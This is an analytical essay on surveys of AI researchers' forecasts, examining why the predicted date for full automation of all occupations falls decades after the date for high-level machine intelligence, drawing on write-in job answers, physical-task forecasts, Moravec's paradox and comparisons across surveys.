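A less flattering explanation is that the respondents were judging their own profession. They know from experience how much of AI research never appears in a published paper, but most have only a rough idea of what surgeons do, and a job looks simpler from outside. Surgeons asked the same four questions might well put surgery last. The survey included no surgeons, so it can't settle this. Slight evidence suggests that respondents found the question about their own job uncomfortable or unusually hard. Its fixed-probabilities form was the most skipped question in the 2023 survey, answered by 90.3% of those who saw it, compared with an average of 96%. That difference is too small to have changed the result much.

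More recent interviews suggest that at least some researchers no longer think of their own automation as remote. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and they probably wouldn't have called it urgent if they expected it near the end of the century. However, the interviewees disagreed about timelines, and they were not a random sample of the field.

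Field and colleagues also found that university researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. This may matter for the ESPAI dates, because the share of people in industry was only 61% as high among those who answered the 2023 survey as among those who didn't. If industry researchers also expect their own jobs to be automatable sooner, a more balanced sample would have given an earlier date. This is a guess, since someone can be skeptical of explosive growth without expecting a late date for one job. A more balanced sample also wouldn't remove the contradiction with HLMI, which has been present since 2016.

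Whatever the cause, the late date for AI researchers limits how early the date for FAOL can be, because full automation includes their occupation. A respondent who has just written "50 years" for AI researchers can't consistently write a smaller number for full automation, even if they expect electricians to be automatable sooner.

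## Which jobs researchers name as the last to be automated

Everyone in the FAOL group first forecast when four jobs chosen by AI Impacts would become fully automatable. Each person then wrote in an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to do so, and forecast its date in the same format.

This write-in question is the closest the survey comes to asking researchers what they think will delay automation. Someone who writes "plumber" probably sees manual skill as the obstacle, unlike someone who writes "mathematician." The answer should also largely determine the person's date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which can't be earlier than the date they expect that last job to be automated.

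Respondents could name only one job, and it only had to be among the last to be automated. A researcher who expects the jobs of plumber, judge and mathematician all to last until 2100 would probably write whichever came to mind first.

### The five largest groups in 2023

Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the 23 job families of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of occupations. The article lists the five families that respondents named most often.

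| O*NET family | Answers | Some of the jobs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 | Software developers, computer scientists, mathematicians |
| Life, physical, and social science | 77 | Biologists, physicists, economists, psychologists |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 | Surgeons, nurses, dentists, pharmacists |
| Management | 49 | Chief executives, legislators, school principals |
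| Arts, design, entertainment, sports, and media | 39 | Actors, musicians, writers, athletes |

AI researchers belong to the computing family. Politicians mostly count as managers, so "senator" and "CEO" land in the same row.

The skilled trades are missing from the top five O*NET job families, which include neither construction (electricians, plumbers and carpenters) nor repair (car mechanics). This should surprise anyone who expected AI researchers to say that machines will master mathematics long before plumbing. Computing, science and management, where most of the work is mental, account for 217 of the 312 answers in the table, or 70%.

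Judges, teachers and priests are also in families outside the top five. One would expect people to name these jobs if they were mainly thinking of work that society prefers to leave to humans.

### What a top-five list leaves open

The trades could be missing from the top five even if many researchers named them. The fifth job family had 39 answers, so any family below it could have had nearly as many. Construction and repair together could have had more than 70, close to the total for all the sciences.

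O*NET also divides manual work more finely than mental work. Besides construction and repair, it has separate families for factory production, farming, cleaning, cooking, personal care and healthcare support, while physicists and psychologists share a single family. If the same answers were sorted into "hands-on" and "everything else", the hands-on group might be the largest, or it might be tiny.

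Computing's share could be anywhere from about 12% to 29% because the article doesn't report how many people filled in the box. The FAOL question had 774 usable answers. If nearly all of those people also named a job, the table covers only about 40% of the write-ins, and more than 450 others would belong to the remaining 18 families or to none. The table covers nearly all the write-ins if hardly anyone outside it named a job.

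The healthcare row also mixes physical and non-physical work. Surgeons work with their hands, psychiatrists mostly don't, and nurses both lift patients and reassure them. Surgeons could account for nearly all of the 56 healthcare answers or hardly any.

The order of the questions may also have affected the counts. Respondents had just estimated when the work of surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, and the job families that include them ranked third and first. Some respondents may have repeated a job already on their screen. Others may have thought they were supposed to name a new one, in which case the computing count is too low.

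Anyone could clear up most of this uncertainty by counting the individual answers, because Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymized responses on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research data. The AI Impacts announcement of the 2024 results doesn't break down that year's write-in answers.

### Do researchers just name work they know?

The two largest job families are computing and science, and the respondents were computer scientists. As with the late date for AI researchers, they may have overrated the work they know best, and people also like to believe that their own jobs need the rarest talents.

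Some of this bias is probably real, but it can't explain all the answers. Even on the highest estimate of computing's share, 71% of respondents named a job outside computing. The 2016 forecasts also suggest that the typical respondent had in mind a job that would be automated later than their own. In the AI Impacts figures for that year, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question gave AI researchers an even chance of becoming automatable within 50 years, and gave the job they had named an even chance within 100. If most respondents had written "AI researcher", the two medians would have been about the same.

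There is also a reasonable case for naming AI research. Once machines can do AI research, they can work on automating everything else, so the remaining jobs might follow within a few years. AI research would then be among the last jobs to be automated, even if it isn't harder to automate than plumbing. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 people about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 53% thought there was at least a roughly even chance that the argument was broadly correct. Someone who agrees, and who thinks robots would benefit as much as software, could name AI researchers for reasons other than professional vanity.

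The forecasts for narrow tasks fit this view. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents put six more than ten years away, and five of those are kinds of research:

- replicating a machine-learning paper
- running a machine-learning study and writing it up
- proving publishable theorems
- solving a famous open problem in mathematics
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world

The sixth is wiring a house. So researchers expected research to be hard for machines even when nobody asked them to compare professions. They may still have been biased, since the same kind of people made both sets of forecasts and could have overestimated the difficulty of research in both.

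Progress since then has made "programmer" look less plausible as an answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading AI companies are close to handing the execution of their research entirely to AI. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing the equivalent of 5.7 days of work for each day worked by a person.

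However, a job in which machines do most of the work early on could still be among the last to be fully automated. The survey's definition requires *unaided* machines. Anthropic's estimate that over 90% of its work involves substantial AI participation covers work at level 3 or higher on a scale that runs up to 5, and at level 3 AI collaborates with people. A respondent who wrote "research scientist" in 2023 could still be right. "Software developer" looks like a worse answer now, though the count of 91 combines the two answers.

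### Why someone might pick a job

A job title is little evidence of why a respondent chose it. Someone who wrote "surgeon" or "chief executive" could have been thinking of how hard the work is or of people's reluctance to accept a machine doing it.

The arts answers are the most puzzling, because respondents to the same survey gave machines at least an even chance of producing a Top 40 pop song and a bestselling novel within ten years, yet 39 people named a job in arts, entertainment, sports or media as one of the last to be automated. These 39 may have disagreed with their colleagues about songs and novels, or they may have been thinking of athletes and actors, whom audiences watch partly because they are human. Under the definition, respondents were supposed to ignore that kind of advantage, so anyone who chose a job for that reason was not following the instruction.

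A second write-in box for respondents' reasons would have been more useful than the O*NET coding. Without those reasons, the write-ins are better evidence of which jobs researchers think of than of why they think those jobs are hard to automate.

### The dates for the last job

The counts also don't show when people expect each job to become automatable. Those who named mathematicians might have written 40 years and those who named electricians 200, or the other way round. A small group with very late dates could affect the FAOL forecast more than a large group with moderate ones. Checking this would require comparing the dates for each job family.

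AI Impacts has published 2016 medians for all the named jobs combined. The table compares them with the medians for FAOL, which the same respondents dated immediately afterwards.

| 2016 median | The job the respondent named | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 50 | 50 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 100 | 90 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 200 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% |
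| Chance within 20 years | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 50 years | 3.5% | 3% |

Respondents gave the job they had named an even chance of becoming automatable within 100 years, but gave *all* jobs an even chance within 90. That is incoherent. All jobs include the named job, so full automation can't come first, and at any date it can't be the more probable of the two:

P(FAOL by year *t*) ≤ P(named job automatable by year *t*), for every *t*.

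Combining different people's answers can't explain the reversal, because if every respondent had given FAOL a date at least as late as the one for the job they named, the median for FAOL would have been at least as late too. So either some respondents contradicted themselves in two consecutive questions, or some answered only one of them.

The ten-year difference is weak evidence, though, because only 97 people got the FAOL questions in 2016, and about half of them had the fixed-probabilities format. When the number of answers is even, the median is the midpoint of the middle two, so "90" could be halfway between one person's 80 and another's 100. Among people with the fixed-years format, the order is wrong only at twenty years, by a hundredth of a percentage point, and right at fifty.

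The similarity between the two columns is more striking. Respondents had named a job *among* the last to be automated, so another job might well outlast it, and a careful person would usually predict a somewhat later date for full automation. Most respondents seem instead to have roughly repeated the date they had just given. If so, the FAOL forecast is largely a forecast for the one especially hard-to-automate job each respondent had just named. People asked about HLMI never had to think of such a job, and their median for an even chance was 40 years.

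Respondents who put full automation earlier than the automation of a job they named may have read "full automation" loosely. Someone who has just written "priest, 500 years" may treat priests as the exception and give the date by which nearly everyone else could stop working, although carelessness would produce the same pattern.

The dates for the named job and FAOL also moved together between 2022 and 2023. The trimmed mean for the named job moved 32 years earlier among people given the fixed-probabilities format, and the one for FAOL moved 38 years earlier, while HLMI moved only 12 years earlier. The size of the shift for the named job is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 59 years. It may not reflect a change of mind about any particular job, because respondents chose the occupation afresh each time. A researcher who would have written "novelist" in 2022 might have written "surgeon"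 in 2023 after seeing ChatGPT.

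## Does physical work explain the gap?

Software might learn to do all the work of an office long before anyone can build a robot that rewires an old house. Someone who expects this could accept both 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, provided the first date is about thinking and the second is about thinking and manual work together. This explanation has four premises:

1. People who got the HLMI question took "every task" to mean every mental task.
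2. People who got the FAOL question took "every occupation" to include bodily work.
3. AI researchers expect robots to match human dexterity decades after software matches human thought.
4. Hands-on occupations, whose core work is skilled physical action on objects or bodies, therefore become automatable last and set the FAOL date.

If all four are true of most respondents, the gap is how long researchers think robots will take to catch up with software. The combined forecasts put that at 69 years, but the raw answers suggest a somewhat shorter delay. In Tom Adamczewski's figures for AI Impacts, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years and FAOL an even chance within 70.

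### Moravec's paradox

The third premise has a long history in robotics. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or do well on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that animals have been evolving to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been doing algebra for only a few thousand. Picking up a cup takes a lot of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain is extremely good at it.

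*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on economic growth, assumes that machines need 10^14 basic arithmetic operations to replace an hour of cognitive work and 10^21, ten million times as many, to replace an hour of physical work. In its worked example, workers' share of income settles at about half once machines have taken over cognitive work, then falls to zero by year 100 as they take over physical work too.

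A factor of ten million is a little over 23 doublings. If the computing power available for this work doubled every three years, physical work would become automatable about 70 years after cognitive work, almost exactly the gap in the survey. If it doubled every year, the delay would be about 23 years. Someone who believes Moravec's paradox could therefore reasonably forecast either 2116 or 2070. The factor of ten million is also an assumption made for illustration, not a measurement.

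Studies of the labor market give the paradox some support. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which applies the paradox to jobs in the United States, cites findings by the economist Michael Webb that AI mainly targets high-skilled tasks, unlike earlier automation technologies. This fits the idea that thinking is easier to automate than manual work, but the findings concern which tasks AI affects, not when machines could do whole jobs.

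### Why trades are hard to automate

A factory robot makes the same weld on the same part thousands of times, and engineers arrange the factory around it. An electrician works in a different building every few days. In an old house, the walls may not be straight, a previous owner may have plastered over a junction box, and a bicycle may be blocking the fuse board.

Much of the work also depends on touch. An electrician pulling a cable through a wall can feel the difference between friction and a snag, and will ease the cable back before the insulation tears. To do the same, a robot would need sensitive fingers and software that reacts within a fraction of a second. It would also have less data to learn from than a language model does, because people have produced an enormous amount of text and a good deal of video of what they do, but very few recordings of the forces on their fingertips.

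Mistakes in physical work can be dangerous, and some stay hidden for years. Suppose a house has 500 electrical connections and a robot gets 99.9% of them right. It would still leave an average of one bad connection for every two houses, and a loose connection can start a fire.

Finally, robots cost money to build. Once a program can draft contracts, running another copy is cheap, but every additional robot electrician needs its own motors, sensors and repairs. A $200,000 robot that lasts five years costs $20 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, and $80 an hour if it works 500, before any maintenance. At $80 an hour, a robot might cost more than an electrician even if it does excellent work.

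These are good reasons to expect electricians to outlast copywriters. They don't show whether the delay should be ten years or seventy.

### What respondents had in mind

The second premise is almost certainly true. People in the FAOL group had just given dates for the automation of truck driving and surgery, so they could hardly have thought that occupations involve only mental work.

The first premise is much less certain. The definition of HLMI doesn't restrict the tasks to mental ones. But the milestone is called high-level machine *intelligence*, and most discussion of human-level AI is about reasoning, language and code. A machine-learning researcher who works entirely on a computer might not think of plumbing unless prompted.

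The survey's list of 39 narrow tasks could have reminded respondents of physical work, because four of the tasks are physical. But Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about only four tasks. With a random draw, about 64% of respondents would have seen none of the physical ones, so they could have completed the whole HLMI questionnaire without seeing any mention of a robot.

Even if respondents thought only of mental work, their forecasts would still be inconsistent. AI research is mental work, yet they expected it to become automatable after HLMI.

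### The dates for physical tasks

The survey's own forecasts for physical tasks are the best available test of the third premise. Three of these tasks were already in the 2022 survey:

- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee
- assembling any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using non-specialized robot hardware
- beating the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometer race through city streets, using a two-legged robot

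In 2023 Grace and colleagues added the task of wiring a new home. The machine gets a one-sentence description of the job and whatever information a human electrician would get, such as details of the house. It must then install the wiring without further human input.

The table compares these four tasks with some of the mental ones. The years come from the preprint. The positions are the tasks' order in the journal article's chart, where 1 is the task respondents expected first.

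| Milestone | Kind of work | Position among the 39 tasks | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Physical | 24 | Under 10 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | Mental | 26 | Under 10 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Physical | 29 | Under 10 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Mental | 30 | Under 10 |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | Physical | 31 | Under 10 |
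| Find and patch a security flaw | Mental | 33 | Under 10 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Mental | 35 | 12 |
| Wire a new house | Physical | 36 | 17 |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | Mental | 37 | 19 |
| Prove publishable theorems | Mental | 38 | 22 |
| HLMI | Every task | – | 24 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Mental | 39 | 27 |

Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a house by 2040. They gave the same odds for writing a good machine-learning paper by 2042, for HLMI by 2047 and for solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050. Someone applying Moravec's paradox would have expected the reverse order, with house wiring last.

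However, the physical tasks are all in the later half of the list, which suggests that respondents considered them harder than average, but not harder than research. The two-year difference between wiring and the machine-learning paper is too small to support a firm conclusion, since only about 250 people estimated a date for each task. But the third premise requires physical skill to lag by decades, and these forecasts show no sign of that.

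The late date for surgeons in the table shows little about whether HLMI respondents were thinking of physical work. The combined forecast for surgeons is later than the one for HLMI, which could suggest that respondents left surgery out. But the forecast for solving a famous mathematical problem is also later than HLMI, and nobody would leave mathematics out of a list of mental tasks. HLMI respondents evidently didn't base their answers on the hardest task they could think of.

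The changes in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023 are also hard to explain by physical work. ChatGPT, released between the two sets of forecasts, showed far more about software than about robots. If FAOL depended mainly on robots, its date should have moved less than the HLMI date. Instead, the expected wait fell by about 35% for both, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL.

The forecasts for physical tasks moved very little by comparison. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, the trimmed mean moved 0.7 years earlier for folding laundry and 0.4 years later for LEGO, and neither change was statistically significant. The trimmed mean for the race moved 3.5 years earlier. This evidence is limited, because a forecast of less than ten years can't move earlier by decades, and a 35% cut would have been about three years. Still, optimism about robots did not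 rise enough in 2023 to explain why the FAOL date moved nearly fifty years earlier.

### Are these tasks too easy?

Supporters of the physical explanation can reply that the four tasks are weak evidence about hands-on jobs. Folding laundry involves handling a familiar kind of object on a flat surface. LEGO pieces are rigid and come with instructions, and running a race involves no handling of objects.

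In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson argues that basic laundry folding happens to suit current techniques very well, so a robot that can do it can't necessarily do other tasks. He thinks general-purpose robots will need new techniques. Stanford HAI, announcing a competition for household robots in *BEHAVIOR challenge charts the way forward for domestic robotics*, likewise says that these robots still struggle in complex real-world settings despite progress in perception and handling objects. However, robots beat Holson's own, harder tests within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

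House wiring is much closer to a real trade, but here too the survey requires less for the task than for the job. The task counts as feasible if a leading lab could get a robot to do it within a year of trying, even if the robot is slow and costs millions. The job counts only when robots are better and cheaper than electricians at work that includes finding faults in old buildings as well as wiring new ones. A researcher could consistently expect a lab's robot to wire a new house by 2040 and electricians to remain cheaper than robots until 2080.

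This is the best reply, and it removes any strict contradiction between the forecast for wiring and a late date for FAOL. But the delay between a lab's first success in wiring a new house and affordable robots for the last of the trades would have to be 76 years, from 2040 to 2116.

Respondents also expected a long delay between task and job in non-physical work. They thought a machine would write a good machine-learning paper by 2042, but that the job of AI researcher would last much longer. If they add decades whenever a question moves from a narrow task to a whole occupation, they would do so for electricians too, and explaining the delay would not require a special theory about robots.

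The first premise also makes the third harder to believe. If HLMI covers all mental work, it covers the design of robots. From 2047 on, machines would be doing robotics research better and more cheaply than people, yet they would need another 69 years to build a competent robot plumber. This is partly defensible, because robotics researchers have to build and test hardware through trial and error, and factories take years to construct however clever their designers are. But these obstacles seem more likely to cause a delay of ten or twenty years than of seventy.

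Other respondents gave a median 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, which also suggests a shorter delay.

### Would hands-on jobs come last?

The fourth premise can be false even if the other three are true. FAOL is reached only when the last occupation becomes automatable. If a researcher expects electricians to become automatable in 2080 and mathematicians in 2110, the FAOL date depends on the mathematicians, and more dexterous robots would not bring it forward.

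The write-in answers give this premise little support, since neither construction nor repair was among the five job families that respondents most often named as the last to be automated. However, the published counts don't rule out that a sizable minority named manual jobs.

Such a minority might be enough for physical work to explain part of the gap. Suppose a quarter of the FAOL group was thinking of plumbers and gave dates centuries away, while a quarter of the HLMI group forgot about physical work and gave early dates. Both would widen the gap between the combined forecasts, even though most people in each group had something else in mind. The published figures don't show how much of the gap physical work would explain.

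### A suggestion missing from the journal version

Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, once suggested the physical explanation themselves, writing in their January 2024 preprint that respondents might be "thinking of automating occupations but not tasks as including physical manipulation". This and the adoption reading, which they suggested in the same sentence, were only possibilities they drew from testing questions.

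In the October 2025 journal article, Grace and colleagues kept most of the surrounding discussion but replaced the sentence about physical manipulation and adoption with a more general remark that participants may "tend to think of these as less closely connected".

The article doesn't explain the change. The authors may have decided they had too little evidence, or a reviewer may have asked them to cut speculation. The omission isn't a retraction, since they still leave the cause open. But anyone who attributes the physical explanation to the authors should cite the preprint and present it as one of several possibilities they raised.

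It is also unclear how much the testing could have shown. AI Impacts says the team refined the new questions for 2023 in interviews with computer science graduate students and others, but the HLMI and FAOL questions date from 2016. Interviewees may have commented on them anyway, but neither version of the article describes what anyone said.

The adoption reading appears clearly in at least one published paper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, describes FAOL as a milestone that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's definition excludes adoption. If people writing about the survey can make this mistake, respondents in a hurry probably can too. The mistake would push back the forecast dates for automating the work of judges and managers as well as plumbers, so it could produce a late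 FAOL date even if respondents weren't pessimistic about robots.

### How to test the explanation

One could sort the write-in answers into hands-on occupations and all others, then compare the FAOL dates given by the two groups of respondents. Each question format would need its own comparison, because the two formats produce different dates.

If physical work explains the gap, people who wrote "plumber" should have given much later dates for FAOL than people who wrote "mathematician". The mathematician group's dates matter most. If they are close to 2047, the gap comes largely from respondents who were thinking about manual work. If they are close to 2116, most of the gap would remain even if every respondent thought perfect robots were imminent.

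Neither version of the article reports this comparison, nor does Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts. The anonymized answers and Adamczewski's code are public, so the main work would be sorting a few hundred job titles. Some, such as nurse, would be hard to classify, and those would be best decided before looking at the dates.

There are probably enough answers to detect a large difference. About half of the 774 people in the FAOL group had the fixed-probabilities format, and the middle 70% of their answers for a 50% chance ranged from 20 to 200 years. If 80 of them named hands-on jobs and 300 named other jobs, a difference of about 25 years should, by a rough estimate, be detectable. The physical explanation predicts a difference at least that large.

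A later date from the plumber group could also reflect general skepticism about AI, since skeptics might be more likely to think of plumbers. The dates for AI researchers can help separate the two explanations. If both groups gave similar dates for AI researchers but the plumber group gave much later ones for FAOL, doubts about robots would be the likely reason. If the plumber group gave later dates for everything, general skepticism would be the better explanation.

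The first premise needs a separate test, because nobody in the FAOL group gave a date for HLMI. In its next survey, AI Impacts could add "including physical tasks such as plumbing" to half of the HLMI questionnaires. If the people who read those words gave dates decades later than the rest, many respondents to past surveys probably left physical work out of their HLMI forecasts.

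## How much later "all jobs" comes than "most jobs"

FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, manual or not, so its date depends on the last one, however early the others come. Suppose a respondent has ten jobs in mind and expects them to become automatable in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2070 and 2116. Half the jobs are automatable by 2040 and nine in ten by 2070, but all ten aren't until 2116. Faster progress on the first nine wouldn't change that date, but removing the tenth from the list would bring it forward by 46 years. The number of people who do the last job doesn't matter either, so a trade with forty practitioners counts as much as truck driving.

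Uncertainty can delay the last job even when no job is unusually hard. Suppose each of ten jobs has an even chance of becoming automatable within 24 years, which was the wait for HLMI in 2023, and the yearly odds never change. If the ten jobs are independent of each other, the chance that all of them are automatable after 24 years is only about one in a thousand. An even chance for all ten takes 94 years:

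(1 − 2^(−*t*/24))^10 = 0.5, so *t* ≈ 94.

The 2023 forecast put full automation of labor (FAOL) 93 years away. The match with the ten-job example is a coincidence, because ten is an arbitrary number, but the example shows that requiring all jobs to be automated could produce a delay as long as the gap between the two forecasts.

The same calculation fits the early dates poorly. It gives all ten jobs a 10% chance of being automatable only after 55 years, whereas the combined forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance after 14. One reason is that real jobs aren't independent. A machine that could learn surgery could probably learn dentistry, and if all ten jobs became automatable together, requiring all of them would add no delay. The mismatch is only mild evidence of this dependence, though, because a minority of respondents who expect all jobs to be automatable soon could also make the 10% date earlier.

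### "Every task" is just as strict

HLMI also requires machines to be able to do all tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the FAOL question as "worded to be logically equivalent to the HLMI question". The word "all" can therefore explain the gap only if respondents took it literally for jobs and loosely for tasks.

That is quite believable. It is easier to search for an exception among jobs than among tasks, because nobody has a list of every task. FAOL respondents had also just named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. And the 2023 forecasts put HLMI before AI solves a famous mathematical problem, so respondents can't have taken "every" very literally.

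If this account is right, people asked about "almost all" tasks should give about the same date as people asked about "every" task, while forecasts for "most jobs" should be decades earlier than forecasts for "all jobs". The wording of other surveys varies enough to allow a rough check.

### From 90% to 99% of paid tasks

The most direct evidence on the last few percent of tasks comes from a survey that Gruetzemacher and his co-authors conducted in the summer of 2018 among people attending three AI conferences: ICML, IJCAI and HLAI, a joint conference on human-level AI. They asked when AI systems could feasibly do 50%, 90% and 99% of all the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. They received 164 complete responses. Unlike in ESPAI, the same people answered for every threshold.

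| Share of paid tasks | Median years to a 10% chance | To a 50% chance | To a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |

For a collection of specialized systems, the even-chance date was 2043 for 90% of tasks and 2068 for 99%, a gap of 25 years. For a single broadly capable system, the medians were 32.5 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%, a gap of 17.5 years.

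Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen respondents gave such an answer for automating 99% of tasks, compared with six for specialized systems automating 90%. The medians leave out these answers, so they slightly understate how far off the whole group thought 99% was.

A 25-year delay is much shorter than a 69-year one, but "all" is stricter than 99%. Among a thousand occupations, 99% leaves ten remaining. If every tenfold cut in the remaining work took 25 years, machines would reach 99.9% in 2093 and 99.99% in 2118. The step from 50% to 90%, a fivefold cut, took 15 years, which roughly fits that pace. The last few percent could plausibly account for the whole gap.

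This extrapolation deserves little weight, however. Given medians of 25 and 50 years, respondents seem more likely to have doubled a round number than to have thought about what the last 1% of work consists of. The questionnaire also presented the thresholds in ascending order, which encourages respondents to give a bigger number each time.

The forecasts depended about as much on who was asked as on the threshold. After adjusting for occupation, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that HLAI attendees expected the 90% and 99% thresholds to be reached in roughly half the time that other respondents expected.

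### Most professions and almost all tasks

Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of AI experts in 2012–13 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, asked about the same milestone in early 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They also went back to people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

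The table compares these surveys with the 2016 ESPAI. For Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the dates are the median number of years counted from 2018.

| Survey | Year | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 AI experts | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI, HLMI | 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
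| ESPAI, FAOL | 2016 | 97 AI researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2138 (or 2136) |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI experts | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 101 robotics experts | The same | 2065 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 548 non-experts | The same | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks, at least as well as a typical human | 2043 |
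| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | The same people | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 289 AI researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 ESPAI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

For tasks, the prediction holds up fairly well. The forecast for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey, and the forecast for "almost all tasks" was 2060 in the survey three years later. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own averaging method, the forecast for "every task" became 2058, two years earlier than the forecast for the looser "almost all tasks."

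AI Impacts made its 2016 definition of HLMI stricter than those in earlier surveys, partly because it feared that people had been picturing a fairly low level of performance. It thought the stricter definition might help explain why its respondents gave later dates than earlier groups had. But Walsh's AI experts gave the same date for the old, looser milestone, which suggests that the stricter wording made little difference.

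The main evidence that the wording matters comes from the 49 returning respondents. Their date for "every task" was 16 years later than the newcomers' date for "almost all", as would be expected if people notice the word "every". But these 49 were already slightly more cautious than the rest of the sample in 2016, when their date was 2062, and their move to 2076 was not statistically significant. Even if the wording explained all 16 years, that would be a small fraction of the gap.

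For jobs, the closest comparison is between Walsh's survey and the FAOL question, which AI experts answered less than a year apart. They gave 2061 for most professions in Walsh's survey and 2138 for all occupations in the FAOL question. Both groups were thinking about jobs, so the switch from tasks to jobs can't by itself explain why the FAOL date is so late. Walsh's respondents had also judged the prospects of particular occupations. The step from "most" to "all" is an obvious possible explanation for the gap.

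The surveys also set different standards. Walsh's survey asked about machines that could match a typical human, while ESPAI asked about machines that were better and cheaper. The series of questions leading up to FAOL may also have affected the answers. And respondents who think most professions are done at a desk may have left manual work out of "most professions". Robotics experts, who know the physical limits of robots best, put Walsh's milestone only four years later than AI experts did, but those who left out manual work would have had no reason to let these limits delay their forecasts.

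Comparisons between surveys can't support fine distinctions. Müller and Bostrom's experts and Walsh's AI experts gave dates 21 years apart for the same milestone, though the groups were different and so was the state of AI. Within Müller and Bostrom's poll, the four groups' response rates ranged from 10% to 65% and their median dates from 2040 to 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both set a threshold of about 90% of tasks, but their dates are 17 years apart. The question format may explain part of that gap, because the 2018 survey asked only for dates at fixed probabilities, which tends to produce earlier dates.

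A twenty-year difference between two surveys is therefore weak evidence about wording. The 77-year gap between "most professions" and "all occupations" is much harder to attribute to the sample. The 2016 FAOL group was small, but larger groups also gave very late dates in 2022 and 2023. The comparison is a reason to take the last-few-percent explanation seriously, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the word "all" and how much from other differences.

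AI Impacts could run a cleaner test at little cost by asking one random group when 90% of occupations will be automatable, another about 99%, and a third about all of them, with the rest of the questionnaire unchanged. If the 90% group gave a date near the HLMI forecast and the "all" group gave a date near 2116, the last 10% of occupations would explain most of the gap.

### Do newer surveys separate mental from physical work?

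The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what a standing panel of experts expected in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A system can meet this definition even if it costs up to five times as much as the professional.

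The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave an 80% chance but expected it in 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply that the probability reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

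This milestone covers only mental work and requires only nine-tenths of the tasks, yet its forecast date is later than ESPAI's 2047 date for every task. That is consistent with the idea that HLMI respondents weren't picturing every task, physical ones included. But it is far from proof, because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and beating the 90th percentile is a high bar. There is also no matching date for physical occupations, which would show how far behind the panel expects robots to be.

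The institute's broader scenarios don't separate the two kinds of work. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked the panel, which then had 339 experts, whether AI progress by the end of 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. On average, the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists and several other groups a similar question between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave rapid progress a 14.0% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and slow progress 38.6%.

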